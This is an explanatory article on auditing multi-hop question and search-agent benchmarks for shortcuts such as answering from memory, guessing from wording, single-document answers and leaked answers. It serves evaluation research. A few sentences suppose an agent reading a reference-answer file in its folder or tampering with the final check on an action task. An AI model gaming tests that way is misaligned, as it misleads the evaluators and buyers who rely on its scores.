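# Detecting shortcuts in multi-hop benchmarks for AI agents

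## Hops, shortcuts and what a multi-hop score claims

A multi-hop benchmark is a set of test tasks in which an AI model must take several linked steps, using what it finds in one step to carry out the next, until it reaches the answer. Most of these benchmarks consist of questions, such as "When did the school attended by this film's director open?" Others give tasks to an agent, a model that can act through tools such as a search engine or a command line. Developers, buyers and safety evaluators read a high score as evidence that the model can work through linked steps of this kind.

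The score usually records only whether the final answer was right. Researchers have known since at least 2019 that models can reach many of the answers while skipping steps, and newer models still do this. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took questions from five benchmarks, chose those that current models had answered correctly, and removed the evidence for one step. On average, the models still answered correctly more than half the time. An audit for shortcuts aims to find out which steps a model had to take to earn its score.

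### A three-hop example

In an invented example, a model is asked "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of Orrin Tower?" and given ten short documents. One, about Orrin Tower, names Ines Calloway as the architect. A biography of Calloway gives her birthplace as Dunmere, and an article on Dunmere mentions that the river Tarrow runs through the town, so the answer is the Tarrow. The other seven documents are irrelevant (a different tower, the life of a sculptor, and so on).

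A *hop* is one step of a task. Each hop produces a result that the next one needs, and the last produces the answer. This question has three hops, from tower to architect, architect to birthplace, and birthplace to river. In that order they form the *intended chain*, the sequence of hops that the benchmark's makers expect a solver to follow. Calloway and Dunmere are *bridge entities*, the intermediate answers that link one hop to the next. The term comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer. To answer it, a reader must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke. A *shortcut* is a route to a credited answer that skips at least one hop the score is meant to measure.

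Published hop counts can be hard to compare because papers count different things as hops. In *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a hop is a reasoning step in a graph of steps that depend on one another, which matches the definition above. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) instead counts the separate texts a solver has to consult, and *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts documents. The question "Is Orrin Tower older than Dunmere town hall?" has two hops by the document count because it draws on two documents, but neither lookup needs the result of the other, and there is no bridge entity to skip.

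### Five ways round the chain

The model may recall the answer. Its training text may have mentioned Orrin Tower and the Tarrow together so often that the model associates one with the other, or it may have included the benchmark itself. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give an example of the first case in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model can answer "United States" because her name and the country so often occur together, without working out that the year was 1984. Giving the model a search tool does not prevent this. According to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), search agents often form a guess from memory and then use the web mainly to confirm it. The paper also reports that they can do this on questions that never leaked into their training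 data, because broad general knowledge is enough.

Sometimes a model can guess the answer from the wording of the question. "Which river" restricts the answer to rivers, and a model could name the river that comes up most often in similar questions. That would rarely work on the Orrin Tower question, because there are so many rivers, but guessing on a yes-or-no question works half the time. In the Olympics example, the phrase "the country of" makes "United States" a decent guess, whoever the question is about. A name in the question can also contain the answer, as it would if Calloway's building were called Tarrow Bank Tower.

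Sometimes one document is enough. If the article on Dunmere is the only one of the ten that mentions a river, the model can pick out the Tarrow without knowing who designed the tower or where she came from. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, describe a real question that asks for the former name of the animal that a particular Congolese reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the old name, pygmy chimpanzee. They conclude that whether a question is multi-hop depends on the question and the evidence together. If the seven irrelevant documents in the Orrin Tower set were replaced with articles about other riverside towns, the solver would need some way to choose between rivers, even though the question would be the same.

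The material may also contain a shorter path that nobody annotated. Calloway's biography might mention a childhood on the banks of the Tarrow, which would let a solver get from the architect to the river without going through Dunmere. Benchmark makers record the chain they had in mind, but they canneasily list all the others. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) gives the example of a question about the father of a man called Kane. The answer is Graham Cornes, and an unrelated web page may happen to mention the two men together. This is why *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ties the difficulty of a search task to the route that identifies the answer with the least effort, even if the question's writer planned a different one.

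Finally, the environment or the grader can give the answer away. An agent working on the Orrin Tower question might find a file of reference answers in its working folder, or its search engine might return a page where someone has posted the benchmark. A poorly written grading program might accept any reply that contains "Tarrow", even a list of every river in the country. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that such failures don't require any strategy from the agent, since a faulty scoring path alone can produce a misleading score.

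Trivedi and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why skipping hops is attractive. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can get the last hop right without the earlier results with probability *r*. Working through all *k* hops succeeds with probability at most *p^k*, while jumping straight to the last hop succeeds with probability up to *r*, however long the chain is. With *p* = 0.9, a model gets a three-hop chain right about 73% of the time and a four-hop chain about 66%. So if *r* is 0.7, working through every hop is more likely to succeed than skipping at three hops, but less likely at four. Lengthening the chain therefore makes the benchmark a better test only if its makers also push *r* below *p^k*. Real hops are not independent, but the direction of the effect seems right.

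### Sufficient evidence and necessary evidence

Most annotation in these benchmarks establishes that some evidence is sufficient to answer the question. For HotpotQA, crowd workers marked the sentences that determine the answer. For *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to confirm that the documents collected for a question would let a person answer all of it. Neither procedure establishes whether a solver *needs* each of those sentences or documents, which is harder to determine because it depends on what else is in the material and on what the model remembers.

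Tao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of necessity. A hop is *conceptually necessary* if the answer cannot be derived from the material that remains after the hop's evidence is removed. It is *behaviorally necessary* for a model if that model answers correctly with all the evidence but fails without the evidence for that hop.

The middle hop is conceptually necessary if, with Calloway's biography removed, none of the other nine documents connects her to Dunmere or to the Tarrow. A model might still answer "the Tarrow" without the biography, because it remembers the fact or because the remaining documents mention only one river. For that model, the hop is not behaviorally necessary.

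A document can also be behaviorally necessary without being conceptually necessary. If a tourist leaflet in the materials mentions that the architect of Orrin Tower grew up beside the Tarrow, the biography is no longer conceptually necessary, but a weak model that overlooks the leaflet will still fail without the biography. Behavioral necessity therefore depends on both the model and the materials. A stronger model, or one trained on more recent text, can get a different result on the same questions, so an audit from last year is limited evidence about a model from this year.

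Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, noted that earlier researchers had built deliberately limited solvers that scored well on multi-hop questions. This proves that the questions permit shortcuts, but not that the models at the top of the leaderboard take them. Finding that out requires testing those models. Their own test detects what they call disconnected reasoning, in which a model handles parts of the evidence separately and never uses one part to select another.

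### When another route is legitimate

Whether recall counts as a shortcut depends on what the score is used to show. Recall is a perfectly good method if the claim is that a model answers questions about buildings correctly. Someone who wants to go fishing near Calloway's birthplace doesn't care how the model came up with the Tarrow. But if a hospital wants to know whether the model can connect facts across the hospital's patient files, recall is a shortcut, because the model has never seen those files and recall won't help it there.

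Shao and colleagues say that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the evaluation as a whole keeps that capability necessary for success. An agent that repairs software normally reads files, but reading one that happens to contain the reference repair changes what the score measures, even if no instruction forbade it.

Benchmark makers disagree about whether agents should get credit for using memory. *Demystifying deep search* accepts valid routes other than the reference chain and gives credit to agents that combine searching with what they already know. *LiveBrowseComp* treats dependence on memory as a failure and tries to rule it out by basing its questions on facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Both choices are defensible, since a company choosing a research assistant would probably want an agent that saves effort by using what it knows, while someone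 testing whether an agent can discover things that are new to it would want to exclude memory. Yang and colleagues study whether models can join remembered facts internally, so their test requires models to know the individual facts already. They disqualify an attempt if the model writes down the bridge entity before the answer, although most other evaluations would welcome this.

The tourist leaflet is a harder case than the file of reference answers, because hardly anyone uses a benchmark score to argue that a model is good at finding answer keys. An agent that finds the leaflet on the open web and stops there has searched rather well, and it deserves credit if the score is meant to measure how well agents find answers online. But it has shown very little about whether it can combine three separate facts.

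An auditor should therefore write the claim down before running anything, because a team that decides which routes count after seeing the results can defend almost any score.

### The benchmarks

Five question sets supply most of the published evidence on shortcuts.

HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Most require finding a bridge entity, and others require comparing two things. In the "distractor" setting, the model gets the two paragraphs behind the question and eight similar-looking ones. In the "full wiki" setting, it has to find the two paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

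2WikiMultiHopQA is larger and was built more mechanically. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia and its structured companion database, Wikidata. Each question comes with its chain as a list of simple relations. For example, the distributor of the film *La La Land* is Summit Entertainment, and the founder of Summit Entertainment is Bernd Eichinger. Some questions combine two relations into one, such as "maternal grandfather" for the mother's father. *ConRAG* (2026) notes that the wording of these questions gives no hint of the bridge. The model gets ten paragraphs for each question.

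MuSiQue was designed from the start to block shortcuts. It joins single-hop questions from existing datasets into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. A filtering step hid the earlier answer from each later sub-question and removed pairs where a trained model could still answer the later part. Each question comes with its full decomposition and, according to *ConRAG*, 20 paragraphs, some chosen to mislead.

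FRAMES is a small dataset of 824 questions written by people. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, asked for questions that need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles and often some arithmetic or reasoning about dates. They removed yes-or-no questions to make guessing harder. The dataset lists the articles for each question but not the hops, so an auditor who wants to test single hops must first reconstruct the chain.

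BrowseComp is a test for agents that use the web. Chen and colleagues report that it has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check, and that it supplies neither documents nor links to the pages that support the answers. Their variant, BrowseComp-Plus, keeps 830 of the questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The strongest agents now do very well on the original BrowseComp. For example, the Chinese model Kimi-K3 scores 91.2% in a comparison by Deng and colleagues.

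### Being handed the documents, or having to find them

A model given the ten Orrin Tower documents has only to read them, while an agent given only the question has to search for the tower's architect and cannot write its next query until it has read the name Calloway. Wang and colleagues stress that each hop supplies the names and conditions for the next search, so the agent cannot know the full path in advance, and an early mistake carries through to the end. The difference is large in practice. On FRAMES, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, answered 47% of questions correctly when given four articles from a single keyword search and 73% when given all the right articles.

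Moving to the open web removes some shortcuts and adds others. A model can no longer pick out the only river when every riverside town in the world is a candidate, and Min and colleagues expected many of the weak HotpotQA questions to become multi-hop for this reason. But the web also has more unannotated paths and more pages where somebody may have posted the answers. Auditors also lose control, because they can delete a biography from a set of ten documents but not from the internet, and live search results change from week to week.

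An agent also leaves a *trajectory* to inspect, the recorded sequence of its actions and observations, which can show that it wrote "Tarrow" in a query before any page had mentioned the river.

Hops can also be actions that change something, rather than lookups. An agent might have to find Calloway's identification number in a register, use it to open the right building file, and correct an entry there. The agent might then take a shortcut by guessing the file or tampering with the check at the end.

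### The order of an audit

The easiest test to run is the *closed-book baseline*, a model's score when it gets the question but no documents or tools. It takes one run per question, and the auditor does not need to know the intended chain. The *single-hop baseline* is the next easiest. It is the score of a solver that can use only one document or fact at a time and cannot combine them. Measuring it requires the documents and often a specially restricted solver.

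*Counterfactual ablation* means running the same task again with only the evidence for one hop removed or changed. The auditor now needs a reliable map from hops to passages, plus an extra run for every hop. For a thousand three-hop questions like the Orrin Tower one, that is 3,000 runs on top of the 1,000 with full evidence, before any control runs. Adding a *competing chain* takes still more work. This is a complete path of evidence that leads to a wrong answer because one relation does not fit the question. For Orrin Tower, it might run through the tower's structural engineer, with a different hometown and river. Someone has to write that text and check that it has not created a second correct answer. Live web tasks and tasks made of actions take the most work, because the auditor can seldom keep the environment fixed and also has to read trajectories.

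Running the tests in this order saves money and also makes the results easier to interpret. If a model has memorized the Tarrow, it will still answer correctly after the biography is removed, just as it would if another document contained an overlooked path to the answer. A closed-book run beforehand helps to distinguish the two cases and saves the auditor from searching for a path that doesn't exist. But a question that every model fails closed-book may still be answerable from a single document, so the cheap tests can rule questions out but cannot show that the rest require multiple hops.

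## Testing for answers that come from memory or from the question alone

In a closed-book run, the model has no documents or tools, and the auditor grades its answers in the same way as in the main evaluation. A model that answers "the Tarrow" in such a run cannot have found that answer in the Orrin Tower documents. The prompt, the choice of models and the number of tries can each change the score a lot.

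### Setting up the closed-book run

The prompt has to tell the model what to do when it is unsure. *LiveBrowseComp* tells models to check each clue against their own knowledge and then make their best educated guess. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long investigation files, tells them to abstain unless they can determine the answer with confidence. Encouraging guesses usually makes more sense in an audit because most benchmarks score both wrong and blank answers as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing in the main evaluation. The audit and the main evaluation should use the same instruction.

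Closed-book scores also depend on how long a model can reason, because longer reasoning lets it work out more from what it remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* switched off reasoning for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its closed-book runs but let the GLM and Kimi models reason before answering. The DeepSeek score is therefore probably too low compared with the others.

To interpret a model's score, the auditor has to run the closed-book test on that same model, since another may answer far more or far fewer questions from memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the questions right at least once in four closed-book tries, and Kimi-K2.5 got 19.7%.

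Cleaning a benchmark before release calls for a panel of models. *RECON* used three models from two families and discarded every question that at least two of them answered correctly from the question alone. This removed 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%), which is surprising because a program had invented all the case files, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Luck explains only a small part of this. Three models picking independently at random from six options would produce at least two right answers about 7% of the time, or about 29 of the 392 questions that had a single correct option, and most of the other formats are harder to guess. The models were presumably using clues in the wording, or knowledge of how investigations usually go.

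Filtering with a panel also artificially lowers the closed-book scores of the panel's own models. GPT-5.1, one of the three, scored only 4.1% closed-book on the questions that survived, but the filter had already removed most of the questions it could answer. A fair closed-book score for the cleaned benchmark requires a model from outside the panel.

### Counting several tries

Models usually give varying answers to a repeated question, so auditors run each question several times. *Pass@4* is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in four tries. If a model succeeds on one try with probability *p* and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is *1 − (1 − p)^k*. A question that a model gets right 15% of the time then has a 48% chance of counting as solved under pass@4. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing gives at least one right answer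 in four tries 94% of the time, which is why *MaP* (2025) avoids multi-try scores on multiple-choice tests.

Allowing more tries per question makes the problem worse. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as the number of tries, *k*, grows, the score approaches the share of questions that the model has any chance of answering correctly. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a large *k* gives flawed reasoning more opportunities to reach the right answer.

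Reports should therefore give the average over tries next to pass@4. MiniMax's pass@4 of 44.5% could correspond to an average of only 11%, if the model got each of those questions right exactly once, which would suggest mostly guessing. The average could also be 44.5%, if the model recalled those answers on every try. Pass@4 is useful for deciding which questions to remove, since even one correct answer shows that the model can produce it without documents. The average is the better guide to how much of an ordinary score could come from memory.

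Average scores and pass@4 scores are easy to mix up. MiniMax's pass@4 on BrowseComp is 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them, which suggests that about 61% of its right answers came from memory. Using its average score with tools, 60.4%, instead of the 73.0% would raise that share to about three quarters.

Auditors can get a steadier estimate of pass@4 by doing more than four runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to calculate the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain at least one success. With two successes in eight runs, 55 of the 70 possible groups do, so the estimate is 79%.

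### Memorized answers and chains worked out from memory

A model that answers "the Tarrow" closed-book may be repeating a direct association between the tower and the river, or it may know the fact for each of the three hops separately and have joined them. In the second case the model has followed the whole intended chain from memory, but the closed-book score is the same in both cases.

The auditor can narrow this down by asking about each hop in a separate closed-book question. If the model can't name the designer of Orrin Tower, it probably didn't get to the river through Calloway. If it gets all three hops right, both explanations remain possible. Reading the model's reasoning helps a little, although a model that writes "Calloway, Dunmere, Tarrow" may have retrieved the river first and filled in the steps afterwards.

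Whether the difference matters depends on the claim. Neither kind of success is useful to the hospital that wants a model to connect facts across patient files, because neither involves reading anything. But the chain from memory is evidence that a model can combine facts at all. *LiveBrowseComp* prompts models to work through each clue, so some of their closed-book successes are probably chains of this kind. The paper accordingly treats closed-book success as a measure of what a model knows and says that it does not prove memorization.

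### Deleting part of the question

In a partial-question test, the auditor deletes the starting entity or a relation from the question and checks whether the model still gives the right answer. For example, the auditor can shorten "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of Orrin Tower?" to "Which river runs through the birthplace of the architect?" A model that still answers "the Tarrow" must be relying on the wording, or on the Tarrow being a common answer. The auditor can also remove the architect and the birthplace and ask "Which river is connected with Orrin Tower?" A right answer then suggests that the model associates the tower directly with the river.

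A right answer to a partial question is more informative than a wrong one. If another river also flows past the tower, a model could name that river when given the partial question and still take the shortcut on the full one. But a right answer can be a lucky guess, especially when there are few possible answers, so the auditor should repeat the test and compare the share of right answers with the rate that guessing would produce.

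In a 2024 study of how well models join remembered facts, Yang and colleagues wrote two shortened versions of each full question. For the Olympics question, one asked about "the year the person was born" without naming Scarlett Johansson, and the other just said "in the year". If a model answered both the full question and either shortened version correctly, the researchers excluded that question for that model.

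This catches guesses based on the wording, but not a direct association between Johansson and the United States, because both shortened versions leave out her name. To limit such associations when building the dataset, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of them. They also asked two models to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped questions about entities whose names reveal it, such as the University of Washington. These filters, along with thinning out the most common question type, reduced about 100,000 candidate questions to 7,232.

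They then took the cases where a model answered both single-fact questions correctly and measured how often it also answered the combined question without first writing the bridge entity. The best models of the time rarely did, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.4% and GPT-4o at 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it reached 92.8%.

GPT-4o's success rate depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. It was 84.5% when the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and 5.7% when the bridge was a year. The researchers suspected that facts about countries appear together more often in training data, but did not test this.

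As a side effect, the filters removed most questions with a country as the bridge, because countries and the things associated with them appear together in so many documents. About 96% of the final questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall figure of 7.6% is close to the result for years. The same model would have scored much higher on a dataset made up mostly of country questions.

Yang and colleagues also built a comparison set with the same mix of question types but without the filters. The models' average success rate was about three times as high on this set, which gives a rough idea of how much shortcuts can inflate this kind of score. The percentages are out of date, since they describe models from 2024 and researchers have since tested newer ones. The filtering method is still useful, and so is reporting results separately for each type of bridge.

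### What search agents know before they search

*LiveBrowseComp* applied the closed-book test to search agents in 2026, using six models and four benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), and GAIA (general tool use). Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, closed-book pass@4 averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with the highest score from Kimi-K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH.

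The average overstates the problem because it includes Humanity's Last Exam, which is largely a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Answering without a search engine is hardly a shortcut on that benchmark, and three of the models gained fewer than ten points on it with tools. The BrowseComp results are more of a problem because that benchmark is supposed to measure searching.

The paper also compares how much each model gains from tools. On BrowseComp, MiniMax gained 28.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4. These raw gains overstate how much better DeepSeek is at searching, because MiniMax had less room to improve. MiniMax answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without tools, so it could gain at most 55.5 points, while DeepSeek started from 20.4% and could gain 79.6. As a share of the possible gain, DeepSeek's lead is much smaller, at 62% to MiniMax's 51%.

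The closed-book scores in *LiveBrowseComp* contradict a claim in *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) that BrowseComp-Plus questions are impossible to answer without supporting documents. *DeepStress* bases this claim on the material being too recent for current models to know. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of models, because *DeepStress* tested small ones, such as GPT-5-mini and open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also replaced agents' search results with generated documents whose quality could be controlled, and agents answered many HotpotQA questions from memory even when every document was false.

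### Searching with the supporting documents removed

*LiveBrowseComp* then had the agents search a version of the BrowseComp-Plus collection without any of the documents that supported the right answer. Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, even though the agents could still answer from memory. All six models scored lower, and MiniMax dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The paper attributes this to the agents' habit of searching for confirmation of a remembered guess, which leaves them without direction when nothing confirms it. As evidence, it classifies each query by whether the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning or in a search result. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% late in the search. When an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in its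 reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

These figures fit the explanation, but an agent can also search by trying out hunches, as people do. An agent that reasons "the tower looks like 1930s work, so I'll check architects of that period" is generating its own query without remembering the answer. The share of self-generated queries measures how much the agent directs the search, and it can be high even if the model doesn't know the answer.

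Misleading documents could also explain much of the fall. The documents left in the collection included "hard negatives", which look relevant to the question but do not help to answer it. In a simpler setting, *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that adding one strongly distracting passage of this kind lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, even though the passage with the right answer was also there. An agent that reads such material for dozens of rounds, with no correct document to counter it, could easily abandon a right answer.

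The agents may also have declined to answer. The closed-book prompt told models to guess, whereas the standard search prompt asked for rigorous, cross-checked research and told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". Suppose an agent suspects that the answer is the Tarrow but finds no page to support it. If it reports that it could not confirm an answer, it has followed its instructions, but the grader marks it wrong.

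Some direct evidence supports this second possibility. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four models BrowseComp-Plus questions without search tools and varied the passages in the prompt. With no passages, Qwen3.5 abstained in 2.0% of its responses and Gemma in 8.5%. With passages that were on the topic but lacked the answer, these rates rose to 41.8% and 57.8%. The other two models hardly changed, and one of them, Nemotron, almost never abstained in either condition. Part of the rise may have another cause, because all the runs without passages included an earlier wrong answer in the conversation, while some of the runs with passages did not. The experiment also covered only questions that the model had first answered wrongly from memory, so it shows that passages lacking the answer can make some models abstain, but not that they make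 models abandon correct answers.

Some researchers would count a refusal to answer as a success. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) also removed the supporting passages, and two search systems then refused to answer 77% and 83% of the time on average. The paper treats the higher figure as better. But agents don't reliably refuse when they should. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that access to search generally makes models worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions. So the 6.2% is compatible with many refusals, many wrong answers, or a mixture that differs from model to model.

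A few more runs would help settle this. The auditor could first sort the failures into wrong answers, refusals and runs that ended without an answer, then repeat the blocked search twice, once with the closed-book instruction to guess and once with unrelated documents in place of the hard negatives. If the instruction to guess restores most of the lost score, the agents still had the answers but were not giving them. If the unrelated documents restore it, the hard negatives were misleading the agents. If neither change makes much difference, the paper's explanation would look stronger.

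Whatever the cause, blocking search is a poor substitute for a closed-book run. An auditor who only blocked search would conclude that the models could answer about 6% of the questions correctly from memory, when the same models could answer 26% without any documents.

### Questions about the last 90 days

The researchers built the LiveBrowseComp benchmark to prevent agents from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one recent fact. These facts come from regularly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and the researchers left out events that had received wide coverage. Human checkers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found a substitute for every recent page.

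It worked, at least for the models of the time, which all scored below 2% closed-book. With search, the eleven models in the main comparison averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drops for individual models range from 13.8 to 35.8 points, lower than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract.

Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not harder overall. However, recent and obscure pages may be harder to find for an agent that depends on one search service than for a person with a browser. Part of the gap may also come from BrowseComp answers leaked onto the web, which would raise scores on that benchmark even if agents remembered none of them.

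The paper suggests that the models with the most inflated BrowseComp scores lost the most. The six models that also went through the closed-book runs on BrowseComp-Plus give only weak support for this:

| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 | BrowseComp, average | LiveBrowseComp, average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
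| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

MiniMax answered more than twice as many questions from memory as Kimi-K2.5, but its score dropped only about two points more. If memory accounted for most of the drop, the difference between the two models' drops should be much larger.

The rankings also changed, though less than the paper implies. GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh of eleven, and DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last to sixth. According to the paper, the rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. With eleven models, that difference could easily be chance, and much of it comes from DeepSeek v3.2. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.9 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. The same three models,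 GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lead on both of these benchmarks. A buyer could still have used the old ranking to choose the best search agent, but would have badly overestimated how often the agent finds things it doesn't already know.

### Recent facts, obscure entities and invented names

For agents that search the real web, asking about recent facts is the most convincing remedy for answers that come from memory, because a model cannot remember what happened after its training ended. But these questions are expensive to produce. LiveBrowseComp kept a question only if three people each tried and failed to solve it within half an hour. At the annotators' rate of about $9.60 an hour, that check costs roughly $14 for each question kept, or $4,800 for the set, excluding the writing, the other checks and the rejected questions.

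Obscure entities stay useful for longer than recent facts because few people write about them, and software can do much of the selection. But filtering changes what the benchmark measures. After Yang and colleagues filtered their questions, almost all the remaining bridges were years. Auditors also can't search the private training data of most models. Yang and colleagues checked their country questions against Google and found that removing pairs that appeared together anywhere on the web lowered the success rate by only about 3% in relative terms. This is reassuring for those questions, but very few were left to test after the removal.

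Models cannot answer questions about invented names and documents from memory unless the benchmark leaks into their training data, and a program can then generate a new set. *RECON* generated 24 case files this way, each about 100,000 tokens long. Replacing the names in existing documents takes less work. But invented material cannot test an agent on the live web. The 190 questions that *RECON* had to discard also show that models can still guess answers from the wording, so benchmarks with invented material should include a closed-book test.

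As models learn more, they can answer more of any fixed question set from memory. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 13.1% of a sample of MuSiQue questions correctly closed-book. GPT-5, from 2025, answered 25.0%, and when it had documents to search, it often supplied bridge entities that it had never retrieved. Some of that increase reflects the difference in size between the two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a year's progress. Models can answer more questions from memory in older, less carefully filtered sets. GPT-4o-mini scored 23.1% closed-book on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 29.4% on HotpotQA, and *GRASP* (2026) found that Google's Gemini did surprisingly well on HotpotQA with no documents and much worse on MuSiQue.

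LiveBrowseComp will also become outdated. The example questions in the paper rely on facts from early 2026, and models trained since then may have learned some of them, so its closed-book scores of under 2% apply only to the models the researchers tested. Rerunning the closed-book test for each new model takes little effort, and keeping the results for each question lets an auditor report a separate score on the questions the model could not already answer. To compare several models this way, the auditor should use only the questions that all of them fail closed-book, so that every model is scored on the same set.

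## Testing whether one document is enough

A question that a model cannot answer from memory may still be answerable from a single document. An auditor can test for this with a single-hop baseline, in which a model reads each document separately and gives an answer and a confidence score each time. The auditor then grades only the most confident answer to each question. If the baseline scores nearly as well as a model that reads all the documents together, most of the questions don't require combining documents.

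The Orrin Tower question takes ten runs, one for each document. Given the document about the tower, the solver finds an architect but no river, so it returns no answer. It also returns no answer when given Calloway's biography. The article on Dunmere mentions a river that runs through a town, so the solver answers "the Tarrow" with, say, 80% confidence, although nothing in the article connects the town to Calloway or the tower. The other seven documents produce no answers, so the Tarrow becomes the final answer. If those seven were articles about other riverside towns, the solver would return eight rivers with similar confidence and pick the right one about one time in eight.

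For this to work, the solver must be able to return "no answer", and its confidence scores must be comparable across runs. A solver that assigns the same confidence to ten different answers will choose among them more or less at random. The auditor should also compare results question by question, because two solvers can both score 60% while succeeding on different questions.

### Early results on HotpotQA

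Min and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to read one HotpotQA paragraph at a time and output an answer along with a "no answer" score. They kept the answer with the lowest "no answer" score. This solver reached an F1 of 67. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer's, so "river Tarrow" scores 67 out of 100 if the reference is "Tarrow". The best system on the leaderboard at the time, which could combine paragraphs, scored just under 70.

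People could skip hops too. Graduate students scored 82 on 200 questions that involved a bridge entity when they had only the supporting paragraph that contained the answer, plus eight irrelevant ones. A group that also had the other supporting paragraph scored 87.

The researchers then read 100 such questions and judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs offered no plausible alternative, as with the bonobo question. In another 26, part of the question was unnecessary. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the description. Eight were ordinary single-fact questions, and the remaining four had faulty annotations.

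These counts don't fit well with the students' scores. If 27% of the questions needed the missing paragraph, and the students had got all of those wrong, their score should have dropped to about 64. They probably knew some of the answers and guessed others from two or three candidates, which can be easy even when a question needs two hops to settle the answer.

Guessing also explains a result on comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first. The single-paragraph solver scored about 54 on those that clearly needed two paragraphs. Most of these questions have only two possible answers, so the score is close to chance and doesn't show that half of them have a shortcut.

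An obvious fix is to choose irrelevant paragraphs that are more likely to mislead the solver. From 50 Wikipedia paragraphs per question, Min and colleagues picked the eight that their solver rated most likely to contain the answer. The solver's score dropped from 67 to 47, but recovered to 60 after they retrained it on questions with paragraphs chosen the same way. A benchmark maker who tested only the original solver would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

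Using a larger collection of paragraphs did less to prevent single-paragraph answers than it seemed to. The solver scored only 38 when it worked from paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia, but the search often missed the right ones. With 500 retrieved paragraphs the solver scored 39, and when the researchers added the supporting paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53. Poor retrieval therefore caused much of the drop, and the solver could still answer many questions from a single paragraph despite hundreds of irrelevant ones.

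*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested a solver that scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It found a right sentence for 57% of questions in HotpotQA and 66% in WikiHop, an older multiple-choice set, compared with 5% to 7% for random picking. One question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. A sentence in the documents describes the Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, which repeats most of the question's words. Finding a right sentence is somewhat easier than answering the question, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers. The same solver reached 88% on SQuAD, a reading test made up almost entirely of single-hop questions, so HotpotQA did require something more.

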